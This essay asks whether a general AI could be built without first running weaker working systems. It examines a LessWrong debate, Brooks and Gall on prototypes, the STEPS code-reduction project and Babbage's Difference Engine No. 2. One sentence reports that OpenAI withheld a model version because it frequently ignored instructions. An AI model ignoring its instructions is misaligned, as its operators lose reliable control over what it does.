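# Can a highly capable AI be built without running working systems along the way?

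## The question, and what counts as a working intermediate system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters disagree on whether its builders must run weaker versions of it first. In most engineering, each version more or less works, and designers learn from its faults what to change in the next. The alternative is a design leap, in which designers greatly improve a design without running any version in between. If such leaps are possible in AI, a very capable system could arrive without anyone having had a weaker version to study.

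Joshua Fox put the question in roughly these terms in January 2013 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the risks of AI. He and Kaj Sotala had posted an assessment of the research plan of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that wanted a theory of safe AI before anyone ran a general one. In the comments a programmer writing as loup-vaillant expected software to become at least a thousand times simpler. Fox answered that people know what an operating system or a web program needs because they have long experience of both. He then asked whether any system, a future AGI included, could go through three orders of magnitude of improvement without somebody running a working system in between. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three of them make a factor of 1,000.)

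Loup-vaillant replied by first disputing the word "improvement". He wrote that programmers had cobbled today's desktop systems together over decades with outdated techniques. The STEPS project, an attempt to rewrite a personal computer's software in a thousandth of the code, had in his view more or less shown that the job would have been about a thousand times easier for people who knew how to do it from the start. He expected the same of any complex system. He hoped AGI could avoid the mess altogether, so that there would never be a bad version for the good one to improve on. He also denied that a designer always needs a working system before refining a design. He was himself refining the design of a metacompiler, a program that produces compilers from descriptions of programming languages. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can carry out. He had not yet bootstrapped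 his metacompiler, which means getting it to process its own source text for the first time.

The metacompiler is weak evidence for so large a claim. Programmers had been writing metacompilers since the 1960s, so loup-vaillant knew from other people's programs what his own had to do. He had not yet run the result, so he could not say whether his refinements were good. The more interesting part of his reply is its condition, that the builders would have had to know how from the beginning. Fox's objection bears on that condition, because with desktop software, people learned how by living with the complicated version for forty years. It remains open whether designers can get that kind of knowledge another way.

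### Prototypes, growth and complete design in advance

Fox's doubt had a long history in software engineering. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, advised teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to plan on throwing their first version away. He thought they would have to do so anyway, because a team finds out what it needs by building the system. Managers who didn't schedule the throwaway, he argued, would ship it to customers by mistake. A version that a team builds to run and learn from is a prototype. Butler Lampson, another designer of computer systems, repeated the advice in 1983, but only for systems that do something new, whose first implementation will probably need redoing. That condition matters a good deal for AGI.

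Brooks later came to prefer growing a program to building one and throwing it away. In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" he recommended getting a skeleton of the program to run early, even if it does nothing useful, and then adding to it piece by piece so that there is always something that runs. This is a form of iterative development, in which a team builds in rounds and uses what each version did when run to correct the next. Such corrections rely on execution feedback, which is information gained by running a program or an experiment instead of reasoning about it.

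Brooks also made observations that support loup-vaillant's view. He called a designer's second system the most dangerous one. The first tends to be spare because the designer is still unsure of himself. Its success makes him confident, and he puts into the second everything he had held back from the first. Brooks saw a related fault in OS/360, whose designers had polished techniques that changes elsewhere in computing had already made obsolete. So designers can learn the wrong lessons from a working system as well as the right ones, and some of the thousandfold excess that loup-vaillant complained of may have come about this way.

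The bluntest statement on Fox's side comes from John Gall, a paediatrician who wrote *Systemantics*, a half-joking book on why large systems fail. *Iterative and Incremental Development (IID)* (Martin, 1999), a column for C++ programmers, quotes him via a textbook by Grady Booch. Gall held that every complex system that works has evolved from a simple system that worked. One designed from scratch "never works and cannot be patched up to make it work", and its builders have to start over from something simple. Programmers call this Gall's law. Read literally, the law would be refuted by a single counterexample, but a defender can nearly always find some simpler ancestor if any earlier machine by anybody counts. The law is much easier to refute if only the same team's earlier versions count.

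Martin gave a reason for believing something like it. He argued that people cannot hold a whole complex system in their heads, so an analysis made without feedback from the later stages of the work is an educated guess. (This claim is about human designers and would not automatically apply to a machine that designed its successor.) He proposed cutting a project into slices, each of which spans the whole program, runs, and shows users something they can judge. He preferred slices that take about two weeks. The team builds the riskiest slice first. While building the second, it discovers that the structure of the first was wrong and repairs it, and the same happens with every later slice. Martin also answered the complaint that forethought would have prevented this rework. He said that forethought is seldom very accurate in a large project, and that the early slices are the forethought, checked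 by running code.

The opposing method is complete design in advance, or big design up front, in which programmers finish the design before writing the program. Its defenders argue that a design takes less work to change than code does. Joel Spolsky, a well-known writer on software, reported in 2005 that one change to a specification had taken him an hour or two, while the same change in finished code would have added weeks to the schedule. Yet the same specification told readers to treat it as a starting point and to expect that some of it would not work as planned once building began. Winston Royce, whom Martin credits with inventing the one-pass "waterfall" sequence of analysis, design and coding, also included feedback between the phases, which Martin says managers ignored. Hardly anybody in this literature defends designing a large program to the last detail and then expecting it to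 run.

All of this is the judgement of experienced practitioners, not measurement. Measuring the risk would require comparable teams to build comparable systems, some in rounds and some in one pass, and a count of what failed. Gall offered an aphorism, and Martin argued from experience without giving figures. Iterative development does have documented successes. An IBM team wrote the space shuttle's main flight software between 1977 and 1980 in 17 rounds over 31 months, about eight weeks to a round. But nobody wrote the same software in a single pass for comparison, and the team worked in rounds because the shuttle programme kept changing its requirements, which is a different problem from a design that doesn't work. The engineers' near-agreement is some evidence that skipping intermediate versions is risky, but it doesn't show how large a leap is too large, and Fox was asking about a factor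 of 1,000.

### Five things that "no working intermediate" can mean

In this report, a working intermediate system is a complete system that somebody runs, that is weaker than the system the project aims to build, and that does some of what that final system should do. Someone who says a project had or will have none may mean any of the following.

- The builders released none. They ran weaker systems in private, and only outsiders saw a jump.
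- The builders ran none at full size. They ran small versions and inferred from them how the large one would behave.
- The builders never ran a whole system, but they did test parts. A component test, which means running one part by itself before the whole exists, can expose a fault inside the part. Faults in how the parts act on one another mostly have to wait.
- The builders ran nothing at all, and relied on proofs, drawings, or reading their own program closely.
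- The builders ran none of their own, but other people's systems already worked, and they learned from those.

These approaches differ greatly in what the designers learn. A company that keeps its models private can collect as much execution feedback as it wants. So can one that runs only small versions, though it has to guess somewhat at how the results carry over to larger ones. Both have working intermediate systems in the sense just given. A team that tests only parts has none, though it still learns from running those parts, and a team that runs nothing has to get everything right by thought. Learning from other people's systems is harder to classify. Fox's remark about operating systems suggests that he would have counted such systems as experience. If so, loup-vaillant's metacompiler did not really answer him, because although nobody had run that design, people had run many other programs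 in the same field.

A company can run intermediate systems without releasing any of them. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence a month later. The founders describe it as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with a single goal and a single product, a safe superintelligence (an AI more capable than people). They say this focus spares them the distraction of product cycles. The founders ruled out products along the way, but this doesn't commit them to a design leap, because they never said they would run no models. They also promise to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and their staff would struggle to check that without running the systems.

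Sutskever had second thoughts even about not releasing anything. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a large benefit in AI being out in public, and that this could justify a less than perfectly straight shot. He also expected the company's model to keep learning after deployment. In the same conversation, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling (getting better models mainly by using more data and more chips), and 2026 onward another age of research. Sutskever is therefore betting on new ideas, which are a possible source of a design leap. But researchers in his field ordinarily test an idea by training a model with it.

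By July 2026 the company had existed for two years without a product or a public demonstration, but it was plainly running AI systems. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reported that it had been developing its systems on Google's chips, and that a new partnership with the chip maker Nvidia should increase its training capacity tenfold. Nvidia had agreed to the deal only after getting a rare look at the company's secret research. Sutskever said that he had research worth scaling up, which suggests that his team had tried it at a smaller size. In late August an investor in the company, Gavin Baker, revealed that it meant to launch its first language model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. The newspaper also relayed hearsay that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model.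 It remains unconfirmed whether the launch took place. A launch would mean that the straight shot includes a released intermediate system, but even without a launch the company has models that it runs privately.

OpenAI provided a clearer example the following month, because its reason for holding the system back is public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reported that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade of its most powerful model, because Astra frequently ignored instructions. Customers will never use that version, but OpenAI's engineers ran it and learned something about the next one that they could not easily have worked out on paper.

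### Simpler is not the same as more able

Fox and loup-vaillant were also talking about different quantities. Loup-vaillant's factor of 1,000 refers to simplicity, meaning that a program a thousandth as complicated would perform the same functions. Anyone can check such a claim, given some agreement on how to count lines of code. A system of 100 million lines would have to shrink to 100,000 and still do its job. The designers can also use the old system as a standard. They know what the new program should do when a user opens a file because the old one does it, and any difference in behavior is probably a mistake.

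An improvement in ability has no such standard. If a program is meant to do what no program has done before, its designers have nothing to compare it with, and they may not be able to say in advance what correct behaviour would look like. The size of the improvement is also hard to state. If a system is a thousand times faster than its predecessor and makes half as many errors, nobody has a rule for combining the two into one number. Someone could therefore accept everything loup-vaillant believed about desktop software and still share Fox's doubt about AGI, since making familiar software a thousand times smaller is poor evidence that anyone can build a new kind of system in one step.

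The two are linked in one way that favours loup-vaillant, which is that people can reason far more reliably about a short program than a long one. If a general AI turned out to have a short, clean design, its builders would have a better chance of getting it right before running it, and Martin's argument about the limits of the human mind would be somewhat weaker. Neither man could know in 2013 whether such a design exists.

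### Four questions for each case

Nine cases are relevant to this question: engineering projects, experiments, research plans and one forecast. They come from different fields and centuries, but they can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

1. What earlier working systems could the designers learn from? The answer separates a true leap from one that rests on other people's steps. It has to cover systems that did part of the job or did it badly, since those teach too.
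2. What did they run before the whole? They may have run small versions, single parts or nothing, and a private test counts for as much as a public one.
3. What went wrong at the first run? A fault that careful reading would have caught says little about the need for running. One that nobody could have foreseen says a lot. Where no first run has taken place, as with a plan or a forecast, there is no answer yet, and the case can supply only arguments.
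4. How much did they then have to change? Almost every first run turns up something. If the designers could put it right in an afternoon and leave the design standing, running the system earlier would have gained them little. If they had to rethink the design, they were in effect running a prototype, whatever they had called it beforehand.

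## STEPS: rewriting a personal computer's software in a thousandth of the code

In the 1970s Alan Kay did much of the early work on personal computing at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. Thirty years later he thought programming had stalled. In the abstract of a lecture, *STEPS Toward The Reinvention Of Programming*, he complained that advances in languages and program design had tapered off over 25 years, and that bloated software had almost cancelled out the gains from faster hardware. In 2006 his non-profit, Viewpoints Research Institute, asked the US National Science Foundation to fund an attempt to find out how much of that software was necessary. The team would recreate personal computing, from the programs that control the hardware up to the word processor and the web browser, in about 20,000 lines of code. The institute estimated that the software in common use ran to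 hundreds of millions of lines.

The team's budget of 20,000 lines would fill one 400-page book. In its first yearly report, *STEPS Toward The Reinvention of Programming* (2007), the Viewpoints Research Institute team admitted that it didn't know the right number and asked whether personal computing inherently takes 2 billion lines, 2,000, or something in between. Loup-vaillant's factor of 1,000 is less demanding than the team's target. It would reduce a system of 100 million lines to 100,000, so the team could have used five times its budget and still supported his claim.

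### How a small language saves code

Most programmers write in a general-purpose language such as C and have to spell out many steps to express one idea. The STEPS team took one task at a time, looked for the mathematics behind it, and designed a small language in which a programmer could write that mathematics almost directly. But every new language needs a compiler, which is usually a long program, so the method saves code only if the compilers are short too.

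Graphics is the component for which the team gave the fullest line counts. Letters and windows are polygons on a grid of pixels, and the edges of a polygon usually cut through some of the pixels. A program that paints those pixels either fully or not at all produces jagged edges. The team derived a formula for how far any polygon covers any pixel, so that a half-covered pixel gets half the colour. Cairo, a widely used drawing library, does this kind of work in about 44,000 lines of C, most of which the team put down to special cases added for speed. Viewpoints Research Institute's *STEPS Toward Expressive Programming Systems, 2010 Progress Report* (2010) gives the size of each layer of the replacement:

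- The drawing program took a little over 300 lines of a new language, Nile. A Nile program is a set of small functions through which data such as colours flow in a stream. The usual rule for laying a translucent shape over a background is A + (1 − a)B, where a is the shape's opacity, A its colour already multiplied by a, and B the colour behind it. In Nile a programmer writes something very close to that.
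- The compiler for Nile took just over 100 lines of another new language, OMeta, and about 700 more to make the result fast enough for everyday use. An OMeta programmer lists the patterns that can occur in a text and says what to put in place of each.
- OMeta's own compiler took about 100 lines of OMeta.

OMeta is a metacompiler, the kind of program loup-vaillant was designing in 2013. Its compiler is written in OMeta, so the team needed an earlier version that already ran to translate it. The three layers total about 1,200 lines, and Cairo is about 37 times as long.

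By the following year the team had added shadows and finer control of gradients, and the drawing program had grown to 457 lines. Amelang, Freudenberg and colleagues (2011), in *STEPS Toward Expressive Programming Systems, 2011 Progress Report*, called it at least 100 times smaller than other existing systems. They were counting the drawing program alone. It seems fair to leave out the basic compiler, since Cairo's 44,000 lines don't include a C compiler either. But the 700 lines of speed improvements belong in the comparison if most of Cairo consists of the same thing, and with them the factor drops to about 38. (OMeta served for all the project's languages, so graphics should bear only part of its cost.)

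The team's networking code was smaller by a similar factor. In 2007 the team wrote TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, in fewer than 200 lines. Many existing versions take 10,000 to 20,000 lines, at least 50 to 100 times as many. These reductions are impressive but closer to a factor of 100 than 1,000. To get further, the team had to remove whole programs. It used one kind of document for email, web pages, presentations and printed pages, where an office suite has a separate program for each. It also planned to do without most of a traditional operating system.

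This makes the total hard to interpret. Amelang and colleagues themselves called good line-count comparisons between such different systems "difficult to impossible". They considered the web badly designed, so they built an alternative meant to feel the same to users. A company selling a browser can't replace the web, because its customers want to read existing pages. So some of the hundreds of millions of lines do work that STEPS never took on.

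### What ran, and what stayed unfinished

The team spent three years on separate parts and joined them in the fourth, naming the result Frank after Frankenstein's monster. Frank was recognisable as a personal computer, with simple versions of spreadsheets, email, databases and web pages. In 2011 the researchers wrote their whole yearly report in Frank. They also used it to give presentations, during which they could edit an example's code and see the effect at once. Nile could keep 5,000 translucent letters falling and rotating on a laptop screen.

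Most of the unfinished work was in the lower levels. In October 2011 the team still had to install the next version of its networking code properly and finish the mechanism that would move computations between machines and replace most of the operating system. It also wanted to redo the connections between Frank's parts. The team had made five years of funding last into a sixth. Amelang and colleagues reported that their code was under 20,000 lines but still depended on "scaffolding", and that one could make only relative judgements until it was gone.

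A year later, in October 2012, the newest version of Frank's graphical layer still ran on top of Squeak, an older and much larger system. *KScript and KSWorld* (Ohshima, Lunzer and colleagues, 2013) reports about 10,000 lines for that layer, including its programming language and the document editor. That was half of the 20,000-line target. The remaining parts might well have fitted into the other half, given how small the graphics and networking code were. But the original aim was a system that used only the team's new code, and a desktop that needs Squeak doesn't meet it. STEPS made a strong case that desktop software is far longer than it has to be, but it did not establish that 20,000 lines are enough.

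### What the team already knew

Even if the team had met its target in full, Fox would still have had a good answer. On the measure that loup-vaillant cared about, the leap was three or four orders of magnitude, and some of the team's members had already built a working system about halfway along it. That system was Squeak, a version of the programming language Smalltalk that comes with its own windows, graphics, editor and compiler. Kay developed it in the 1990s with several people who later worked on STEPS, including Dan Ingalls and Ted Kaehler. Squeak had about 200,000 lines, which made it some 500 times shorter than a system of 100 million lines, though the comparison is rough because Squeak did less than a commercial desktop. Going from Squeak to 20,000 lines would have meant a further reduction by a factor of ten.

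They also knew what the finished product had to do. They took windows and text editing from PARC, the menu bar from Apple's Macintosh, a panel of commands from Microsoft Office 2007, and tools for building things on screen from Etoys, a programming environment for children. The project did not aim to improve on these. Viewpoints Research Institute recalled that when its researchers first invented such an interface at PARC, making it work for ordinary users had taken by far the most effort and experiment. In STEPS they could start from the results. This is the best evidence for Fox in the record, because it comes from people who had both invented such an interface and built one from known results.

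The team worked towards the final design by building systems and trying them. In 2007 it wrote that the work would involve "making something like the system before we can make the system". Its languages were small enough to build, try and discard. When the researchers came to connect the parts, they weren't sure which scheme would work best, or even whether they knew the best one, so they put Frank together quickly to have something to criticise. The individual parts held up well, but after using Frank the team most wanted to rebuild the "connective tissue" between them. Ohshima and colleagues describe a smaller example, in which they used the first working version of their document editor to make further pieces of its own interface.

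The team originally planned to write programs in their simplest form, run them on a supercomputer if necessary, and optimise them for speed later. But the graphics code ran faster than expected, and a little optimisation made it usable on a laptop. The team then decided to try to make the first round of programs good enough for daily use. Some of these researchers had been building graphics systems since the 1970s, yet they misjudged how fast their own code would be until they ran it.

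### Was the complexity avoidable all along?

Loup-vaillant answered the objection that Kay's team knew too much by arguing that hindsight shows how much of the complexity was avoidable. If 20,000 lines can do the job now, the argument goes, they could have done it in 1980 on a fast enough computer.

He is right that the length of the shortest program for a task doesn't depend on what anybody knows, but people's ability to find that program does. STEPS is evidence that a short design for a desktop exists. Its designers had forty years of desktops to look at, so it isn't evidence that designers can go straight to a short design without earlier systems to learn from.

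Loup-vaillant's argument also requires accepting the distinction Brooks drew in "No Silver Bullet" but rejecting his estimate of how much accidental difficulty remains. Brooks divided the difficulty of software into essential difficulty, which comes from the ideas a program has to express, and accidental difficulty, which comes from the way people produce programs, for instance from clumsy languages. He argued that no single invention would make programming ten times more productive within a decade, because earlier inventions had already removed most of the accidental difficulty. He pointed out that removing all the rest would yield a factor of ten only if it took up more than nine tenths of the work. By the same arithmetic, a factor of 1,000 needs 99.9 per cent of the work to be accidental. Ohshima and colleagues lean towards Loup-vaillant's view, and say their early experience taught them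 that much of the complexity of personal computing is accidental.

STEPS doesn't settle this in loup-vaillant's favour, for two reasons. Brooks was writing about effort, and lines of code are a poor measure of effort. The 2011 report has eleven authors, and the project took six years to write fewer than 20,000 lines, or about 3,000 a year for the whole team. Most of that time went into finding shorter ways to write programs. A desktop a thousandth as long took far more than a thousandth of the work, at least the first time. Brooks also counted fitting in with other systems as essential, including file formats that a programmer didn't choose and may dislike. Kay's team avoided some of that work by designing its own web, so some of what it cut was essential in Brooks's sense, even if it was ugly.

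The accidental complexity in desktop software could still be very large. The team thought harder about familiar problems and cut the code for graphics and networking by a factor of 40 to 100. Loup-vaillant had good reason to be impressed, since most readers of Brooks would have expected much smaller savings.

### What would serve as hindsight for a general AI

Kay could learn from forty years of desktops, and the builders of a general AI would need a similar source of experience. Earlier AI programs are one candidate. If designers learn from them what to keep and what to leave out, they may produce a clean and much better design. But in that case somebody will have run working systems along the way, which was Fox's point.

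The other candidate is the human mind, which already works and didn't need a programmer to build it. STEPS gives this idea some support. Kay's team observed what existing systems did for their users and found its own, much simpler ways to produce the same effects. This wasn't reverse engineering, so the team had little need for the source code of Windows. Perhaps designers could treat human thought in the same way. But Kay's team could list what a word processor does, and could find a formula for the part of the list that concerned polygons and pixels, whereas nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence. People can sometimes recognise a good scientific idea, but they can't write down what it takes to have one.

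A recent case shows how much it helps to have a complete program to work from. Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described porting its 535,496 lines from Zig, the language he first wrote it in, to Rust. The port took 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day, with the help of AI agents, which can write, run and correct code. Kay's team had needed six years to write a twenty-fifth as much code, but it also had to invent the design, which Sumner already had.

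The old program supplied the design, including quirks that may never have been written down. Whenever it was unclear what a piece of the Rust version should do, the answer was in the Zig version. The agents could also run Bun's tests, built up over years of work on the old version, to find out which behaviour they had broken. These tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so they work whichever language Bun itself is written in. They gave very good execution feedback because the correct result of every test was known beforehand.

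The port is therefore impressive evidence of how fast agents can rewrite software, but very weak evidence about design leaps. Without the Zig program, the agents would have had to invent an architecture, though the tests could still have caught many of their errors. Without the tests as well, they could have produced half a million lines of Rust just as quickly, but Sumner would have had little reason to trust the code. The builders of a new kind of general AI could test it on problems people have already solved, but those tests would help little with abilities that nobody has yet.

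## Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2: drawn in the 1840s, first run in 1991

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, drew his Difference Engine No. 2 between 1847 and 1849. He had much less to go on than Kay's team, who could use a working desktop whenever they wanted to know how their own should behave. His design was for a hand-cranked machine of about 8,000 metal parts that would calculate and print mathematical tables. Babbage never tried to build it, but the Science Museum in London built it from his drawings, and in November 1991 the calculating half produced its first full table. This is probably the best historical evidence that someone can design a complicated machine correctly on paper. But the drawings contained mistakes, one of them serious, and Babbage had already run smaller machines of the same kind.

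### Making tables by addition alone

In Babbage's time, navigators, bankers and engineers relied on printed tables that people had calculated by hand, often with errors. Babbage wanted a machine to do the calculations. Multiplication is hard to do with gears, but the method of finite differences avoids it. The table below gives the first six squares, the differences between neighbouring squares, and the differences between those differences.

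| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 2 |

The last column is always 2. The square of 7 can be found by adding 2 to 11 to get 13, then adding 13 to 36 to get 49. Repeating these two steps gives every later square. This works because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which grows by 2 whenever n grows by 1. Every polynomial, which is a sum of powers of x with fixed multipliers, such as 3x² + 5x + 1, also has a column of constant differences. If the highest power is the seventh, the seventh differences are constant. Logarithms and sines aren't polynomials, but a polynomial can approximate them closely enough over a short stretch of a table.

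Doron Swade, the museum's curator of computing, led the project and described the machine part by part in *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2* (1996). Its chapter *Calculation* explains that each number occupies a column of 31 toothed wheels, one for each digit, with the units at the bottom. Eight columns hold the result and seven differences, and in each cycle the machine adds every column to its neighbour.

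Carrying was the hard part, because adding 1 to a row of nines moves every wheel, and in earlier calculators the last wheel had to supply the force for all of them. Babbage split addition into two steps. First the machine adds all 31 digits at once, and any wheel that passes from 9 to 0 sets a latch. Then a shaft turns, and its arms, arranged in a spiral, reach the latches one after another up the column. Where a latch is set, the arm moves the next wheel on by one. If that wheel also passes 9, it sets the latch above just before the next arm arrives. Because the arms act in turn, the shaft never has to push more than one wheel at a time.

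A designer can use arithmetic to work out beforehand what number each column should show after fifty cycles, and geometry to work out how far an arm of a certain length will push a wheel. The machine is also easy to check. Each value depends on the one before, so if the last value in a table is right, the earlier ones almost certainly are too. Wedges slide between the teeth after each movement, and if a wheel has stopped between two digits, a wedge hits a tooth and the machine jams. Babbage boasted that his engines would either give the right answer or jam.

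### What Babbage had already run

Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation* that Babbage tried out a small model in 1822. He then began Difference Engine No. 1 with government money. The design called for about 25,000 parts, and his engineer, Joseph Clement, made about 12,000 before the two fell out over payment in 1833 and work stopped.

The year before, Clement had assembled about 2,000 of the parts as a demonstration piece. The catalogue page *Science Museum, London INV-1862-89* (2014) lists 18 figure wheels in three columns, the number of columns needed for a table of squares. The piece still works perfectly. It lacks a printer but is a complete calculator, so this report counts it as a working intermediate system. Difference Engine No. 2 has 248 figure wheels, in 8 columns of 31, or about 14 times as many. By this rough measure, Babbage's increase in scale was a little over one order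 of magnitude, while Fox had asked about an increase of three.

Babbage spent much of the time between the two difference engines on the Analytical Engine, a programmable machine designed to multiply and divide, which existed almost entirely on paper. The Science Museum Group's list of the drawings includes an "Addition No. 4" and a "Carriage No 6" (carriage was his word for carrying), so he evidently drew several versions of the basic mechanisms. He learned enough from them to draw a second difference engine with a third of the parts of the first and ten more digits. Reworking drawings is a kind of iteration, but it gives no execution feedback.

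A difference engine had already run before Babbage drew his second one. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about Babbage's work, completed one with a wooden frame in 1843, and it ran successfully in front of the Swedish Royal Academy. Swade, in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (1993), calls Babbage's engines larger and more sophisticated, and gives no sign that Babbage took anything from the Swedish machine. Nobody had run a difference engine of No. 2's size or design. Babbage made no experimental pieces for it, according to Swade's *Babbage Difference Engine #2* (1999), a talk at Stanford University.

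### The mistakes in the drawings

Allan Bromley, a computer scientist from Sydney who had studied Babbage's papers for years, proposed in May 1985 that the museum build the engine in time for Babbage's 200th birthday in December 1991. Babbage had left twenty main drawings and some tracings, with almost no written explanation. The drawings showed the shape and purpose of the parts, but not what materials to use or how precisely to make them. The museum's team added the missing details in about fifty new drawings for the calculating section. It postponed the printer, which has another 4,000 parts.

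The worst mistake was in the carry mechanism. As Babbage drew it, the wheels turned in the wrong direction for the latches, so a wheel passing 9 would have run into its latch and stopped. This seems to have been a drafting slip, though the team wondered whether he had done it on purpose to foil industrial spies. The engineers fixed it by making every second column a mirror image of its neighbours, though they could also have changed the controls so that the wheels turned the other way, or put an extra wheel between the columns. The parts weren't quite symmetrical, so mirroring them put a tooth where there should have been a gap. The team had to turn the parts by two and a quarter degrees and allow for this throughout the design.

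Some readers of the online edition of Swade's technical description argued that the mechanism would work as drawn if the steps ran in a different order. Tim Robinson, who built a model of the engine, replied that that order would slow the cycle, and that Babbage's timing diagram assumes alternating columns. If he is right, Babbage had the correct arrangement in mind but drew it wrongly.

The table lists this error with the other main faults and the way each came to light.

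| Fault | How the team found it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels turn the wrong way for the carry latches | Study of the drawings | Every second column mirrored |
| A carry mechanism for the seventh difference, which never changes | Study of the drawings | Left out |
| No way to re-engage the clutch that stops the machine at the end of a page | Study of the drawings | One of two lugs left off |
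| Handle too hard to turn | Warning from outside engineers | Optional four-to-one gear |
| Wheels slip while the operator enters the starting numbers | Trying Babbage's procedure | Eight sliding locks |
| Drive arms catch on the wheels | Running the assembled columns | Bevelled edges on the arms |

The drawings also gave inconsistent sizes for some parts, and showed a different gap between the second and third columns than between the other columns. After puzzling over the gap for a long time, the team concluded that the draughtsman had worked inwards from both ends and had not bothered to redo the drawing when the two halves did not meet properly.

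Before ordering the full set of parts, the museum built a small test piece that added one two-digit number to another. An operator worked it by hand through eleven stages, confirming that the mirrored carry mechanism functioned. Swade (2000), in *The building of a time machine*, says that the team expected to finish the test piece in a year and took four. He attributes the delay partly to faults in the drawings and partly to upheaval at the museum, where the project had to start again twice. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how hard the design was to correct.

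### Six months of jams

The engineers finished assembling the calculating section in May 1991. Science Museum Group's *Babbage's Difference Engine No 2, 2002* dates its completion to June, but by then it still hadn't completed a full calculation because it kept jamming. Babbage had left no good way to find the cause, since the engineers couldn't disconnect the drive from the calculating section to test them separately. Instead, they went along the machine with a screwdriver, feeling for play, until they found where it had locked. A ratchet stopped the handle from turning backwards, so they freed jams by gripping the cams (the shaped discs that time each movement) and forcing them back a little.

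One cause was the drive arms, which drop into place inside the wheels before turning them. They had cleared the wheels every time on the test piece, but they caught constantly on the engine's full columns, especially on wheels showing 0 or 9, where there was least room. Component tests often miss faults like this, which appear only in the full machine.

Setting the starting numbers caused another surprise. Babbage's written procedure began by setting all the wheels to zero, but no locks held them there, and as the shafts swung back, friction dragged some wheels along by unpredictable amounts. In his 1993 article, Swade lists the missing locks among the faults the team found in the drawings. In his more detailed chapter *Build*, he says the flaw became evident when the engineers tried the procedure. That seems more likely, since the drag varied from wheel to wheel.

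Outside engineers had predicted, from the number of wheels, that nobody would be able to turn the handle. Babbage's admirers on the team doubted this but added a reduction gear anyway. The engineers were right, but they hadn't considered the actual obstacle, a cam that drives the locking wedges. It was so steep that an operator could not have forced the handle past it without the gear.

Other predictions held up very well. The team wasn't sure it had worked out the shape of some cams correctly, so it cut half of each pair, ran the mechanism, and let an inked roller trace the shape the other half needed. The tracings matched the drawings almost exactly. The engineers also left room to adjust the timing of the cams during assembly and never needed it. Most of their trouble came from friction, slack and small differences between parts. They had expected parts made by computer-controlled machines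 to be interchangeable, but had to adjust many by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch.

On 29 November 1991 the machine calculated the first 100 values in a table of seventh powers. The printer followed in 2002, seventeen years after the project began. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* reports that the whole engine works as Babbage intended. While Swade and the senior engineer, Reg Crick, were writing up the printer's new drawings, they noticed that they had misunderstood parts of the mechanism and changed the design before anyone built it.

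### Did the corrections amount to iteration?

In one sense, the team did rely on running systems along the way, because they ran a test piece, then the engine, and changed parts because of what happened. If the museum had made the machine exactly as drawn, it would have jammed at the first carry, and Babbage could not have claimed that his design worked. Swade said that the team had resumed an interrupted project, and that Babbage would have met the same problems if he had taken his drawings to a workshop.

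But the corrections were small compared with the design. None changed the method of calculation, the number of columns or the way carrying works in principle. The largest, mirroring the columns, altered the layout but kept Babbage's mechanism. The builders did not have to scrap a first engine and draw a second. Swade calls the gap between the drawings and a working machine "one of engineering completeness rather than logical or operational principle". The list of faults supports his judgment, though he had spent years vindicating Babbage and may have been inclined to say so.

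The team also restricted itself to techniques that Babbage had used or could have used, so the corrections owed little to modern engineering. But the engineers did measure Clement's surviving work to find out how precisely he could make a part, and they analysed its metal before choosing their bronze. So even the team that completed the design learned from machinery that Babbage had built and run.

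The engine worked after six months of debugging, so it counts against a strict reading of Gall's law, under which a complex system designed from scratch can't be patched into working. A defender of the law can reply that the engine wasn't designed from scratch, since Babbage already had the working piece from 1832, and I think that reply is fair. Babbage did show that someone with a small working machine can design a much larger one on paper.

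### Why this design could be worked out in advance

Babbage's biggest advantage was having a fixed task. Mathematics determined the correct table before the machine existed, and he could calculate any entry by hand. Kay's team had much the same advantage, but the builders of a general AI would mostly lack it.

Babbage also worked with rigid parts, many of them identical. The 4,000 parts of the calculating section follow only about 1,000 designs, and the machine repeats one adding unit many times, so a sound argument about one unit covers most of the others. The argument fails where the metal isn't quite rigid. The finished engine tends to jam if someone turns the handle too slowly, apparently because some levers bend under the load and fall behind. Software avoids this problem because its instructions don't bend or rub against each other. But a designer can know exactly what each instruction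 does without knowing what millions of them will do together. If an AI learns from data, its behaviour also depends on the data, so its designer can't predict it from the program alone.

Finally, the engine could be tested exactly, by checking whether its wheels showed the right number. A general AI's builders would have tests this good only for some abilities, such as arithmetic or writing a program to a precise specification.

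The Analytical Engine would be a closer comparison with general AI, because Babbage meant it to carry out whatever calculation its user put on punched cards. He refined it at intervals until he died in 1871, but never seriously tried to build it at full size. We can't tell from its drawings whether his success on paper extended to a more general machine.

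## TeX and Cleanroom: programs written in full before they were run

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, decided to finish writing his typesetting program TeX before trying it out. Unlike Babbage, who never had the chance to run his second difference engine, Knuth could have run TeX at almost any point while he was writing it. TeX turns a text file containing commands for formulas, headings and tables into printed pages. Knuth began writing it in September 1977 and began debugging it (running it to find and correct errors) on 10 March 1978. He logged his changes from that day on and published the log, with a commentary, in *The Errors of TEX* (Knuth, 1989).

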